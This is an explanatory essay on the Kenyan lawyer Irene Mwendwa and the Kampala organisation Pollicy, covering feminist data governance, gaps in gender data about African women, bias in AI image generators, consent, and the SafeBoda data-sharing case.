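# Irene Mwendwa and Pollicy on feminist data governance in Africa

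## Who are Irene Mwendwa and Pollicy, and which positions are Mwendwa's own?

Pollicy is a feminist civic technology organisation based in Kampala, Uganda. Civic technology uses software, data and design for public ends, such as helping people deal with their government. Irene Mwendwa is a Kenyan lawyer who joined Pollicy to work on advocacy, became its executive director, and has since moved to the African Women's Development Fund. Pollicy's researchers argue that African women are poorly recorded in data, and that companies and governments take data from Africans who gain little from it. The researchers also argue that feminist principles should guide data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, hold, share and use data.

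Other people wrote most of the research behind that argument. Mwendwa was for some time the person who explained it in public, so readers can easily credit her with her colleagues' findings.

### Pollicy's origin and work

Neema Iyer, an artist and technologist with a master's degree in public health, founded Pollicy after working on large mobile-phone projects across Africa, according to *Neema Iyer*, a profile from Stanford's centre on philanthropy and civil society (PACS). Pollicy (2026), an illustrated history of the organisation, dates the founding to 2016, but the summary of Pollicy's *What Keeps a Community Alive?*, a toolkit Iyer wrote in 2026, implies 2017.

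Pollicy's name combines opinion polling and policy making, as Mwendwa explained in an interview with Kerley for *Forum Q&A*, a series from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation. She said its mission was to improve government service delivery. Stanford's description from Iyer's time as director is similar: improving how citizens and government deal with each other over public services. Pollicy's feminist and continental ambitions are more prominent now. It says it has grown from teaching data literacy to shaping how data are governed and resisted, and it reports more than 100 projects, with core operations in six African countries and Australia.

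Much of this work is teaching. Pollicy makes games, including an interactive story about online threats and a card game about data privacy. Since 2019 it has run DataFest, which began as a Kampala event on using data in decisions and became an annual African conference. It also trains local politicians. Mwendwa explained why in a 2023 podcast from Development Gateway, a non-profit that works on data for development. She said mayors, councillors and county assembly members can raise the subject in schools, hospitals and the public meetings that Kenyans call *baraza*, and so reach rural people whom national debates miss.

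Pollicy criticises the technology industry but also works with parts of it. It funds its work project by project. Rights CoLab, which studies how civil society groups organise themselves, lists its funding sources as partnerships with technology companies and with non-profits such as Mozilla and Access Now, fees for online courses, and some crowdfunding. Iyer also sits on a women's safety advisory board at Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to the speaker list in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track*.

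### Mwendwa's career

Mwendwa comes from Machakos, southeast of Nairobi, and studied law at Kenyatta University, according to TechCabal's April 2026 profile, *Irene Mwendwa wants to prove the internet's design is a women's rights issue*. Her first known post at Pollicy was program manager for feminist movement building and advocacy. On the Development Gateway podcast, she said she led strategic initiatives and feminist movement building. She said she drew on about ten years in different fields of law to show established civil society groups, in Kenya and at the pan-African level, how internet questions connect to their existing work.

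Pollicy's executive director position opened early in 2023. In *We're Hiring*, Pollicy asked for a feminist leader with at least ten years in research or program management and a knowledge of African technology regulation. That notice is undated, but Great Uganda Jobs' *Executive Director job at Pollicy* (2023) listed the same vacancy with a deadline of 29 March. Mwendwa was still in the earlier role when she recorded the podcast, where she mentions research from April 2023, so she must have been appointed after that. By 2025 Iyer's title was founder and advisor.

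When Mwendwa left Pollicy is less clear. She was still executive director when she spoke to Kaplan ahead of a June 2025 conference for *Data literacy is about building informed, active citizens*, an interview for the German magazine *D+C*. That November, the University of Cape Town introduced her for an online talk as a lawyer working on technology policy, without mentioning Pollicy. TechCabal didn't mention Pollicy either in April 2026. Its journalist described her as building a portfolio on women political leaders and turning what they say into funding opportunities for the groups that support them, which sounds like a job at a funder. The African Women's Development Fund (AWDF) welcomed her as its new Director of Partnerships and Voice in an undated notice that was online by September 2026.

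Mwendwa most likely left Pollicy between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, perhaps before the November talk, but a later date is possible. Open Government Partnership's speaker profile, *Irene Mwendwa*, still listed her as Pollicy's executive director in July 2026, though such profiles are often out of date.

It is unclear who leads Pollicy now. The organisation's April 2026 account of itself named no director. Iyer still writes for Pollicy, as the November 2026 toolkit shows, but Iyer could have written that as an advisor, so it is weak evidence of a return to lead the organisation.

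### Three kinds of data

Pollicy's writers call their approach Afrofeminist. Afrofeminism is feminist thought that draws on the varied experiences of African women and treats patriarchy, colonialism and imperialism as linked. This is a stronger commitment than the one in Pollicy's job advertisement, which defines feminism as the belief that all genders should have equal rights and opportunities. Someone could hold that belief and still see a badly designed dataset as just a technical fault, whereas an Afrofeminist would also ask who designed it, for whose benefit, and whether the arrangement has a colonial history.

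Mwendwa's own account is even looser. When the podcast host asked why Pollicy works through a feminist lens, she said that no one had yet defined the idea well, that everyone deserves to enjoy the internet, and that people society has traditionally excluded should help shape the technology.

Three terms for data recur in this literature, and an example about SIM cards shows how they differ. Suppose a telecom company registers every SIM it sells, using a form that asks for the buyer's sex. When a researcher asks how many of its customers are women, the company replies that it has no figures by sex.

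The company has this information for each customer, but either nobody has added it up or nobody will release the total. If an analyst counted the registrations and found, say, that 4 million out of 10 million were in women's names, the company would have *sex-disaggregated data*, which is data reported separately for women and men. Producing it takes little work once the form has a box for sex.

The figure of 40 percent may still mislead. Some women use a SIM that a husband or brother registered, perhaps because they lack an identity document. If women use half a million of the lines registered to men, and men use none of the lines registered to women, the share of lines that women use is 45 percent. *Gender data* are sex-disaggregated data that also take account of the norms and biases that shape what is asked, who is asked, and how. To get them, the company would have to ask who uses the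 phone, who pays for it, and why the line is in someone else's name. A manager who had only the 40 percent figure might order an advertising campaign for women when the obstacle is paperwork.

*Feminist data* are gender data gathered and analysed by feminist methods, which treat participants as co-producers of knowledge. In this case, women who use the phones would help write the questions and interpret the answers. They might not want some questions asked at all. A file that links a woman's number to her identity document and to the name of the man who controls the line could harm her if the wrong person got it, and she is better placed than the company to see that risk.

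All feminist data are gender data, and all gender data are sex-disaggregated, but some users may not need feminist data, the most demanding kind. A regulator checking whether women are losing access from one quarter to the next could do a lot with a simple count of users by sex, and working with participants takes time and money. The company in the example has not disaggregated its data by sex.

Mwendwa mostly says "gender data" when she talks about this subject. She told Kerley that it is valuable because it "draws out power dynamics", which fits the middle definition, and she did not distinguish it from feminist data. One of her influences is an article about the "vulnerable data subject" by two law professors in Brussels. She recommended it on the podcast and said she had joked with colleagues that it was their new feminist data bible.

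### Who wrote and said what

Iyer, Chenai Chair and Garnett Achieng wrote Pollicy's 2021 report, *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. Bobina Zulfa wrote the 2024 report, and Mwendwa was one of its reviewers. Since a reviewer reads the text and can object to it, Mwendwa probably knew the argument and did not fundamentally disagree with it, but that is not enough to attribute any particular sentence to her. The 2023 manifesto is a collective text, so no clause in it can safely be credited to one person.

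The best evidence for Mwendwa's own positions is her interviews, though some keep closer to her words than others. The podcast is the closest because it is a recorded conversation, but its software-generated transcript is full of errors, such as "policy" for "Pollicy" and, it seems, "Nehemiah" for "Neema". It covered whether communities, as well as individuals, should have rights over data. Mwendwa said that existing data rules exclude and exploit people, that African developers rely on frameworks from the global north which don't fit their circumstances, and that African states enforce their own laws weakly. She also described a trip in November 2022 to Silicon Valley technology companies and the White House, where people discussed the European and Asian markets at length and Africa came up "here and there". She wanted regulators to recognise that Africa is also a market and a source of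 solutions.

Even on the podcast, Mwendwa was sometimes reporting other people's work. She introduced the point that data from Africa inform products elsewhere as a finding of research that Pollicy's founder had commissioned. She plainly agrees with the finding, but her repeating it adds no new evidence, so anyone who wants to test it has to go to the research.

By the time of the *Forum Q&A* interview, Mwendwa was drawing her examples from artificial intelligence. The interview is undated, but it was online by April 2025, and in it she refers to "the recent protests in Kenya", most likely those of mid-2024 against a finance bill. She argued that image generators trained on skewed data show African women in menial work, and that people who use these tools for campaign posters get pictures with women in the crowd and never as candidates. She thought young voters who see only such pictures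 will be less likely to take a woman's candidacy seriously. She named no tool and gave no count of images, so her account of the images is an observation by someone who follows elections closely, and the effect on voters is conjecture. The interview is a fair guide to her views but a less certain one to her phrasing, because Kerley and a colleague condensed and edited it.

The 2025 *D+C* interview covers disinformation, data literacy as a defence against it, and letting communities help build the datasets that train AI systems. Maureen Kasuku, a colleague at Pollicy, contributed to the answers, but the magazine doesn't indicate which parts are hers. Many of the answers also describe Pollicy's projects, so the interview is best read as the organisation's position, given in Mwendwa's name while she led it.

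The Cape Town event of 13 November 2025, a conversation between Mwendwa and the Nigerian feminist scholar Ololade Faniyi, is even weaker evidence of Mwendwa's own positions. The university's announcement listed questions for the two speakers, including how African feminist thought might redefine sovereignty. The announcement is evidence that Mwendwa agreed to discuss that question, but not of how she answered it.

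In the TechCabal profile, Mwendwa's statements are hard to separate from the journalist's. In direct quotes, Mwendwa says that the people who build technology work to "a white male standard", that the public enjoys memes about male leaders but punishes women leaders for the same kind of content, and that governments struggle to take platforms to court when the companies have no local offices. The journalist added the line that polarisation is "a feature, not a bug" of the platforms' business, and the statistics, including a fall in women's share of cabinet posts worldwide from 23.3 to 22.9 percent between 2024 and 2025. The journalist also paraphrases Mwendwa as attributing the decline in women's numbers to the lack of consequences for online attackers. That is a large causal claim to rest on a drop of 0.4 percentage points, and without her exact words it's hard to know how firmly she holds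 it.

Mwendwa's interviews move from the rules for data in 2023 to social media platforms and women in politics in 2026. Part of this shift is probably a real change, since her work in 2026 was about women political leaders, and part comes from the interviewers, who chose the topics. She was already interested in women politicians on the podcast, where she said that online hate was discouraging women candidates from using the internet, and that Pollicy could no longer collect posts from the platforms as it had around Uganda's 2021 election. In 2026 she also repeated, in nearly the same form, her complaint that Africans supply data for other people's products.

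Mwendwa told TechCabal that she prefers to be called a "tech lawyer". She said people in rooms where decisions are made call her an activist to diminish her, implying that activists are emotional and lack expertise. Some tech lawyers work on profits and some on infrastructure, she said, while she works on "tech and society", making sure that people can keep using technology without being harmed by it.

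## What did the research find about how data represent African women?

Pollicy's researchers describe two problems with data about African women. Nobody has collected figures on some subjects, and a company, ministry or agency has figures on others that women's groups can't get or lack the skills to use. The evidence comes mostly from two small interview studies, published in 2021 and 2024, and from other organisations' statistics.

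### How the 2021 study worked

In *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, Iyer, Chair and Achieng (2021) asked how African feminist groups use data and, in particular, what those groups could get from social media companies. They reviewed the literature and mapped the groups, using their own contacts, an advisory board and web searches to find more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa. They describe the list as incomplete.

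They then interviewed 20 people in English, French and Portuguese, from lone activists to members of organisations with more than 20 staff. They used the interviews to plan four online focus groups, two in English and one in each of the other languages. Five feminist organisations, including Akina Mama wa Afrika and HOLAA!, sat on the advisory board. The board commented on the design throughout and suggested people to interview.

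The study covered 20 countries, with roughly one interview per country. That is enough to identify kinds of obstacles, but not to show how common each one is or how countries differ. Iyer and colleagues make one comparison, reporting that interviewees from English-speaking countries knew more about data and the risks of digital data than those from French- and Portuguese-speaking countries. With so few people in each language group, two or three unusually well-prepared interviewees could account for the difference. The researchers' contacts and the board helped choose the interviewees, so the study probably missed the most isolated groups.

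### Why feminist groups struggle to use data

Participants often complained that data weren't broken down by sex. One interviewee said that opponents regularly dismiss the group's advocacy because it has no figures on how social policies affect women and men differently. In a focus group that discussed the SIM card problem, one participant suspected that telecom companies had coded the data badly or weren't interested.

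Groups that rely on national surveys may also wait years for the first figures on whether a new policy has helped women. One interviewee's organisation used two household surveys, one run roughly every four years and the other every five. Donors paid for them, and the government could not afford regular surveys of its own.

The Demographic and Health Survey programme, which produced one of those two sources, ended in January 2025 amid US funding cuts, according to *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee by Abdel Ghany (2026), an Oxford researcher who uses the data. The programme had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. Abdel Ghany reported that it was the only source of annual estimates of child or adult mortality for 86 countries.

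Even where data exist, the organizations that hold them often make them hard to get. An interviewee found it quicker to collect new data than to ask the government for what it already had. Civil society groups withhold data from one another because they compete for the same donors, and companies charge prices that only other large companies can pay. Academic journals are expensive too, even when the research uses African data. One academic, who called Russian pirate sites "our Robin Hood," admitted to downloading material from them.

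Language barriers exclude more people. An interviewee complained that the World Health Organization and UN Women publish their Tanzanian data in English and never in Swahili. Another said that web searches on any subject bring up Brazilian sites and hardly anything about Angola. Most software for collecting and analysing data is also available only in English or another Western language.

A small group that pays for a survey has less to spend on shelter, healthcare or counselling, and one interviewee thought the government should be collecting the data. One group collected its own data but couldn't process them because nobody there had research training.

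Some interviewees distrusted the official figures they could get. One said that national data show very high access to education but don't track who drops out. Iyer and colleagues also give the example of police who report fewer sexual assaults after making them harder to report. Splitting those figures by sex would not fix them, because the women police sent home would still be missing from the count. This is the practical reason for wanting gender data as well as sex-disaggregated data.

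Donors nevertheless ask for large amounts of evidence. One interviewee said that for a feminist, one woman's death from an unsafe abortion is reason enough to act, but donors and policymakers want to know how many women have died and who has verified it. Another had seen a donor turn down a proposal to collect data on the trans community because it was not a priority. Without funding, such a group can't produce the figures it needs to get funded.

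### Why interviewees wanted stories to count as evidence

Feminist groups are often good at collecting life stories and case studies, but the women interviewed said that governments and funders value this material less than statistics. Iyer and colleagues say this is because critics object that such findings can't be generalised and policymakers prefer figures they can use straight away. One interviewee called gathering and telling experiences together "a very African way of collecting data", which suggests that funders who accept only statistics are also dismissing a tradition of sharing knowledge.

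The interviewees were not against counting, though. Most meant statistics when they talked about data. A trans activist wanted data so that society would count trans people and accept that they exist.

Whether stories deserve more weight depends on the question. A woman's account of how police sent her home can show why the official number of assaults is too low, which a larger count of police reports would not. But a ministry can't use her account to decide whether it needs three new clinics or thirty. Stories also leave people out. A focus group participant recalled a project on female genital mutilation in rural communities, where women needed men's permission to attend the discussions. Women who were refused permission are missing from the stories, as they would be from a survey.

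### The figures borrowed from other studies

Iyer and colleagues took their main statistics from other sources, because twenty interviews can't measure how much data is missing. One of these statistics is that sex-disaggregated data existed for only 52 percent of gender-relevant indicators (standard measures such as school completion rates) in the national databases of 15 African countries. Iyer and colleagues credit the figure to Data2X, a gender data programme that began at the United Nations Foundation. It comes from Open Data Watch's *Bridging the Gap* (2019), a joint project with Data2X.

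Countries varied widely around that average. Ghana had gender data for 83 of the 104 recommended indicators, or about 80 percent, according to Devex's *Gender data gaps*, a news report on the study. South Africa updated its indicators most often, averaging 4.9 observations for each. Ethiopia averaged one, enough to describe women's position in a single year but not to show whether it is improving.

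Much of the other 48 percent may never have been collected at all, rather than collected without being split by sex. Wahabzada (2021), in *Improving Gender Data to Advance Gender Equality*, combined the African results with similar studies in Latin America and Asia, covering 25 countries. Half of the indicators had sex-disaggregated data, 18 percent had data without the breakdown, and 32 percent had no data. Nearly two-thirds of the gap was therefore due to data that didn't exist in any form. If African countries follow the same pattern, requiring all official statistics to report women and men separately would close just over a third of the gap.

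Global data availability has improved. UN Women's *Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) puts it at 57.4 percent for the UN's gender equality goal, up from 47 percent in 2022. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 52 percent, because it covers the whole world and a different set of indicators. It also counts data "for any point in time", so one old survey can be enough for an indicator to count. United Nations (2026) reports a larger improvement across all the development goals, with the global database going from having data for about half of the indicators in 2016 to nearly all of them by March 2026. But an indicator can have data without having separate figures for women, or any figure for a particular African country.

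The improvement may not last. UN Women reports that nearly seven in ten national statistics offices have had their funding reduced, although the web version, *The Gender Snapshot 2025* (2025), gives about six in ten. Feminist groups also have less money to fill the gaps themselves. Funding to women's rights organisations worldwide fell by 28 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to *One in three gender equality institutions weakened in two years* (Banerji, 2026), a news report on the 2026 edition of the *Gender Snapshot*.

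The other borrowed figures concern internet access, which affects how many women appear in data from apps and websites. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that 28 percent of women in sub-Saharan Africa were online. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* cites 2025 figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, showing that 31 percent of African women use the internet, against 40 percent of men. The ITU's region may not cover exactly the same countries as the 2020 estimate.

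The gap in internet use between women and men in Africa has narrowed. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reports that Africa's parity score, the share of women who are online divided by the share of men who are, rose from 0.70 in 2019 to 0.78 in 2025. A score of 1 means equality.

Mobile internet figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, show the same trend. Iyer and colleagues quote its estimate that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 37 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2019, with gaps ranging from 13 percent in South Africa to 48 percent in Uganda. Devex's *Urgent action is needed to close the mobile gender gap* gives the regional gap as 29 percent, from GSMA's 2025 report, and GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* gives it as 26 percent in 2026. A 26 percent gap means that if half of men use mobile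 internet, about 37 percent of women do.

| Measure | Figure in the 2021 report | Newest figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of gender-related data | 52% of indicators, 15 African countries | 57.4%, gender equality goal, worldwide (2025) | No |
| Women who use the internet | 28%, sub-Saharan Africa | 31%, Africa (2025) | Roughly; the regions may differ |
| Mobile internet gender gap, sub-Saharan Africa | 37% (2019) | 26% (2026 report) | Broadly, though GSMA may have revised its method |

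If Africa has equal numbers of women and men, and 31 percent of women and 40 percent of men are online, women make up about 44 percent of its internet users. A dataset that drew evenly on those users would lean slightly towards men. The bigger problem is that it would omit the 69 percent of women who are not online, who are probably poorer and more rural than those who are.

Abuse also drives some women off online platforms. In an earlier Pollicy survey across five countries, 28 percent of women had experienced gender-based violence online. Of those, 14.5 percent deleted or deactivated an account, which is about 4 percent of all the women surveyed. That wouldn't change the overall balance much, but the figure excludes women who stay online and post less.

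### The 2024 study of four countries

According to Pollicy's *Shifting the Data Highway*, the organisation followed its first project with a study of data governance. That study, reported in Bobina's *Unlocking the power in gender data* (2024), drew on four focus groups and twelve interviews in Ghana, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia. The participants included policymakers, regulators, business representatives, lawyers, journalists, human rights defenders and data analysts. Bobina sorted what they said into themes and also reviewed published work.

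Bobina concluded that sex-disaggregated data remain scarce in conventional sources and that hardly any policies require them. A civil society interviewee in Ghana had found little or nothing about breakdowns by sex in the policies the group examined. The interviewee said that without such breakdowns, nobody can tell whether a programme has helped as many women as men.

This seems to conflict with Ghana's position at the top of the 2019 ranking. Both could be true if Ghana's statistics office publishes figures on women that other officials don't use when they write or monitor policy. Mwendwa described such a pattern in Kerley's *Irene Mwendwa on Women, Data, and Democracy*, saying that government agencies other than national statistics organisations usually work with whatever general data they receive. Ghana's problem would then be mainly that officials don't use the data they have, and collecting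 more would do little to solve it.

Bobina also argues that bias affects what officials think is worth measuring. Policymakers now take the physical effects of violence against women seriously, she writes, but still treat online violence as insignificant. None of the four countries had explicit rules on it. She also objects to studies that calculate what violence against women costs the economy, because they make equality depend on a business case. Much of this argument comes from her reading rather than the interviews. Her passage on how people treat personal accounts and indigenous knowledge as inferior closely follows the wording of the 2021 report, and two of that report's authors reviewed hers. The studies' agreement on this point is therefore not independent confirmation.

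The study's main weakness, which Bobina acknowledges, is that most participants knew little about gender data or data governance. She also warns that the findings don't generalise to the continent. The lack of knowledge is informative in one way, since the participants included people who make and enforce policy, but it also makes their accounts of how much gender data exists less reliable. Bobina adds that their limited awareness mirrors the state of the field across Africa, but interviews in four countries can't show that.

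Bobina's treatment of gender causes another difficulty. She argues for intersectionality, the idea that sex, class, race and other sources of disadvantage combine to shape a person's life, but adopts a binary definition of gender for the study. A researcher using only two categories of gender can still compare rich and poor women, or women with and without disabilities, but can't say anything separate about non-binary people. The researcher may miss trans people too, even though trans activists in the 2021 interviews had asked for data about their communities.

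Intersectional statistics are also expensive because they require large samples. Suppose a national survey reaches 2,000 people, half of them women. If 60 percent of the women live in rural areas and 5 percent of those have a disability, the survey includes just 30 rural women with disabilities. Even with perfect random sampling, an estimate for that group could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Interviews may be the only affordable evidence on a group this small. An Angolan interviewee in the 2021 study had looked for material on women with disabilities and found nothing.

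### Mwendwa's claims about AI

Mwendwa extends the argument to AI systems, which learn from data that other people have collected. She told Kerley that image generators put African women in menial jobs but give African men higher-status work. She also said that a request for an African country of the future with good roads might produce a picture with tarmac but no streetlights or footpath, while the same request for a US city produces something close to a utopia.

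She blames the training data. Her remark to TechCabal about a "white male standard" also concerned how people present data, and build technology from them, in ways that leave out African women's vigour and colour. She linked this to the internet's origins in English and to the falling number of women of colour at technology companies since the companies began cutting their diversity programmes.

Nobody can repeat what she saw without knowing the models and the exact prompts. For a proper test, researchers would ask several current generators for, say, a hundred images each of a Kenyan village and a Kenyan parliamentary candidate, without mentioning sex. They would have reviewers record what the women and men in each image are doing, and compare the results with real employment and election figures. A picture of women selling vegetables in a town's market is accurate if most traders there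 are women, even if it is also a cliché. But if a third of the doctors are women and the generator draws only men, it makes an existing inequality look worse.

Mwendwa said that AI-generated campaign posters show women only as voters, never as candidates. The strength of that evidence also depends on how many posters were checked. If someone looked at 30 and saw no woman candidate, the true share of women among the candidates the generator depicts could still be as high as roughly 10 percent. If women were a tenth of the real candidates, those posters would be weak evidence that the generator was biased. The person making the poster also chooses the prompt, and may have asked for a male politician with a crowd.

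Her account is plausible, because image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to repeat common combinations. But the tools she described were at least 20 months old by December 2026, and newer ones might behave differently.

She told Kerley that widely used apps already collect plenty of data in Africa, but that technology companies lack senior people who would use that data well. She therefore wants the companies to hire more Africans. If she is right, gathering more data about African women will not by itself change what the systems produce.

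In the interview with Kaplan, to which a colleague contributed, Mwendwa claimed that an AI system trained on 1,000 diverse, well-documented examples is better than one trained on 10,000 random ones. She gave no evidence, and whether the claim is true depends on what "random" means.

Mwendwa probably meant "random" in the everyday sense of examples gathered without much thought. In the statistical sense, a larger random sample is usually more accurate. If 40 percent of a town's phone owners are women, a random sample of 1,000 owners will usually give an answer within 3 percentage points of that, and one of 10,000 within 1 point. But if a carelessly gathered collection overrepresents men and gives an answer of 30 percent, adding more examples from the same source will not correct the error, and the random sample of 1,000 will be more accurate.

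Training an AI system is more complicated than estimating a percentage, but the same trade-off applies. A small, varied set can help most when developers adjust a model that has already learned from a lot of other data. It is much less likely to be enough to train a language model from scratch. Good documentation helps developers notice who is missing, though it doesn't make the examples more accurate. To test the claim for an African language, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on each set, and compare them on speech or text from people who appear in neither.

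The other claim was that AI which understands Kiswahili slang or regional nuances "will always outperform generic global models". Read literally, this is close to true by definition for slang, since a system that understands slang better will do better on it. Whether systems built for a region understand it better than the largest general models is less clear. Regional systems have the advantage of local text and testers. General models have far more data and computing power, and can apply what they learned in one language to another.

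"Always" is too strong a word when comparing local and general models. A local model might be better at Sheng, the Nairobi slang that Mwendwa said fact-checkers serve poorly, but worse at answering a medical question in standard Swahili. The two categories also overlap, since many local models are general models with extra training on local text. Companies keep replacing the general models, so a local system that led in 2025 could have fallen behind by the end of 2026. Her claim is most believable for tasks that depend on local usage, but even there someone would have to check it language by language.

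## Why do they say data are taken from Africans without real consent?

Filling the gaps in data about African women means collecting more data from them, but Pollicy's researchers think companies and governments already take too much on bad terms. They use "data extraction" or "extractivism" to mean taking data from people who have little say in its use and gain little from it. The rest of this section roughly summarizes their argument, combining the 2021 and 2024 reports.

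1. Companies and governments collect a lot of data from Africans.
2. Most of those people don't know what happens to their data and can't control it.
3. Much of the value goes to someone else, often a company abroad.
4. Laws are missing or weakly enforced, so people who object have no practical remedy.

Few people would dispute the first step of the argument. Iyer and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused data from millions of Facebook users to target voters in countries including Nigeria and Kenya. They also cite allegations that the Chinese company Huawei helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The claim about value is the least documented. Neither report estimates what African data are worth or how much of that value leaves the continent, and advertisers generally pay much less to reach a user in Kampala than one in New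 York.

### Mwendwa's version

On the Development Gateway podcast, Mwendwa said that Pollicy's researchers keep hearing about "a lack of agency over how our data is generated and used". She blamed unequal power between ordinary people, the platforms and national governments. She said technology companies use information from Africans like her without meeting the needs that matter most to those people. She thought data should benefit the place they come from before they inform products for the global north.

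Mwendwa told Kerley that companies exchange African data in partnership deals whose benefits to African societies are hard to identify. She also said that data leave the region and feed tools that generate fake images and videos, which then come back through apps that candidates use to intimidate their opponents.

Mwendwa named no deal, so nobody can check who gained from one. The argument that data taken from Africans comes back to harm them is also weaker than it sounds, because a forger can often make a convincing fake of a Kenyan candidate by uploading a few photographs to a tool whose developer never sought out Kenyan data. The fake still harms the candidate, but stopping data extraction might not prevent that harm.

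### The SafeBoda case

The most detailed example in the 2021 report is SafeBoda, a Ugandan motorcycle taxi app. Iyer and colleagues write that the company "sold unsuspecting clients' data" to CleverTap, a US firm, but Uganda's regulator reached a different finding.

Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights group, reported in July 2020 that SafeBoda was sharing personal data without its customers' knowledge, and petitioned the Speaker of Parliament. The Speaker ordered an investigation by the National Information Technology Authority (NITA-U), which enforced the data protection law at the time. NITA-U published its findings on 25 January 2021, according to Daily Monitor's *We are improving our privacy rules*.

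Privacy International's *A win for Unwanted Witness* quotes the report of the regulator, NITA-U, which established that SafeBoda had shared users' data with CleverTap, its supplier of software for mobile marketing and managing customers. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and details of each user's phone. SafeBoda relied on its users' consent, but its policies had not told them who might receive their data. NITA-U concluded that the consent was neither specific nor informed, and that the disclosure was therefore unlawful.

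NITA's report found that SafeBoda did not sell users' data, according to a summary by the law firm AF Mpanga and the Nile Post article *NITA report clears SafeBoda on customer data selling claims*. Even the newspaper article that Iyer and colleagues cite has "illegally shared" in its title, so "sold" looks like their error.

A buyer pays for data and can usually use them for its own purposes. A data processor such as CleverTap handles data on a client's behalf, and the client normally pays. So money probably went from Kampala to the United States along with the data. The case is good evidence that users didn't know where their data went, but poor evidence that foreign companies get rich from African data. The company that broke the law was the one operating in Uganda, not the American one.

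AF Mpanga says NITA-U made recommendations instead of punishing SafeBoda, and warned that the company risked prosecution if it ignored them. SafeBoda had until the end of May 2021 to name the recipients of data in its privacy notices. The company updated its staff handbook and replied that the meaning of consent was still open to interpretation. Techjaja, a Ugandan technology site, complained that the revised terms still required passengers to accept everything or stop using the app.

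A passenger who must accept marketing analytics to get a ride home may now be informed, but she still has little choice. Unwanted Witness wanted companies to ask for consent to each purpose separately and let users refuse anything the service doesn't need.

### Why a signature is often not enough

Better notices could have solved much of SafeBoda's legal problem. They would do little for some of the people that feminist groups work with.

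Some women are kept out of research because they need a man's permission to take part. This requirement also casts doubt on the consent of those who do take part, since a woman whose husband has told her to attend may not feel free to say no.

Asking a guardian to consent on a girl's behalf can expose what she wants to keep private. The age at which someone can join an online service without a parent's agreement ranges from 13 to 18, depending on the country and the platform. Iyer and colleagues give the example of a girl who wants contraceptives in a community that forbids sex before marriage. If a service or a researcher asks her guardian for consent, the guardian learns that she wants them.

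Survivors of violence may agree to an interview and then find that retelling the story hurts them in ways no consent form could fully describe in advance. One interviewee in the 2021 study needed enough detail to record a case but didn't want the person to "recount trauma details".

This is why Iyer and colleagues include *ongoing consent* among the feminist principles that data collection often lacks. They don't set out a procedure, but the term implies that a participant can change her mind after agreeing. A group interviewing survivors might ask for consent before the interview, again before the painful questions, and again before sharing the transcript with another researcher.

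Withdrawing consent works best early on, while a researcher can still delete the transcript. Researchers can't recall a printed report, and an AI developer who has trained a model on the transcript may be unable to remove every trace of it without retraining. Asking for consent again later means keeping a woman's contact details, which is a risk if someone at home reads her messages.

### Control over data, and whose control

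Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, makes a more basic criticism of consent forms. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2018 interview in which she argued that technologists should stop tinkering with consent and ask how data flows could share burdens and benefits fairly. She said the flows should also respect the values of the area of life involved, such as health or democracy.

Her wider theory, *contextual integrity*, holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. For example, a patient tells a nurse that she is pregnant so that the clinic can treat her. Passing this to a doctor fits the clinic's norms, but passing it to her employer doesn't, even if she signed a form allowing it.

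Iyer and colleagues also want African women to have "full control over personal data and information online at all levels", which means that each woman decides how her data are used. On Nissenbaum's view, some uses are wrong even if she agreed to them, and others are acceptable even if nobody asked her. If a husband demands access to his wife's location, full control lets her hand it over under pressure, while a rule that stops the app from offering such access would protect her. Full control for everyone would also let an attacker have a survivor's statement erased because it names him.

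The two positions are compatible if "full control" means a strong right to refuse, in addition to limits that nobody can waive. That is probably the best reading, though Iyer and colleagues don't state it explicitly.

How much control communities should have is also unclear. The podcast host asked Mwendwa what marginalised groups lose when systems are built around individual rights, and what individuals lose when systems are built around groups. Mwendwa replied that current systems create dependence and can't suit everyone's needs. She wanted protections that embrace African cultures and a role for excluded communities in decisions, but she didn't say what individuals might lose if systems were built around groups.

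Earlier in the conversation, she defined digital rights as human rights exercised online, drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which mostly protects individuals. So she seems to want communities to participate without individuals giving up their rights. This is difficult when community control and individual rights conflict. For example, if men speak for a village, giving the village control over its data could leave women there with less say than before.

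### Being counted and being exposed

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge the "paradox of exposure", a term they take from the data scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. Being counted can bring a group recognition and services, but it can also expose the group to surveillance and harm. The trans activists who asked to be counted face this risk, because a hostile official could use a list of trans people to find them.

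The Kenyan technologist Angela Oduor Lungati describes a similar "paradox of inclusion" in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*. She argues that AI systems struggle with African languages partly because data are lacking, so more representative datasets would help. But such data, including biometric information, are often collected without meaningful participation or protection for the people who supply them.

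Publishing totals instead of names helps protect privacy, but it can make the data less useful. Suppose a health survey finds 40 trans people across eight districts, five in each. A table by district and age could contain a cell with only one person, whom neighbours might recognise. A common precaution is to hide any figure below some minimum, say ten. Every district figure would then disappear, leaving only the national total of 40. A ministry could see from that total that the group exists, but not where to put a clinic.

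Iyer and colleagues reply that African women accept the need for data but resist mass collection. This is a sensible answer for a small survey with a clear purpose, where participants can help decide what is worth the risk. The trade-off remains for AI, because training a language model usually takes far more text or speech than a group of volunteers can check line by line.

### When is scraping acceptable?

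In the D+C interview, Mwendwa objected to scraping content without consent. Scraping means using software to copy large amounts of material from websites. *Ethical AI Development in Kenya*, from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, supports her concern, reporting that developers get much of their training data by crawling and scraping the web and that many African copyright laws don't explicitly address AI training.

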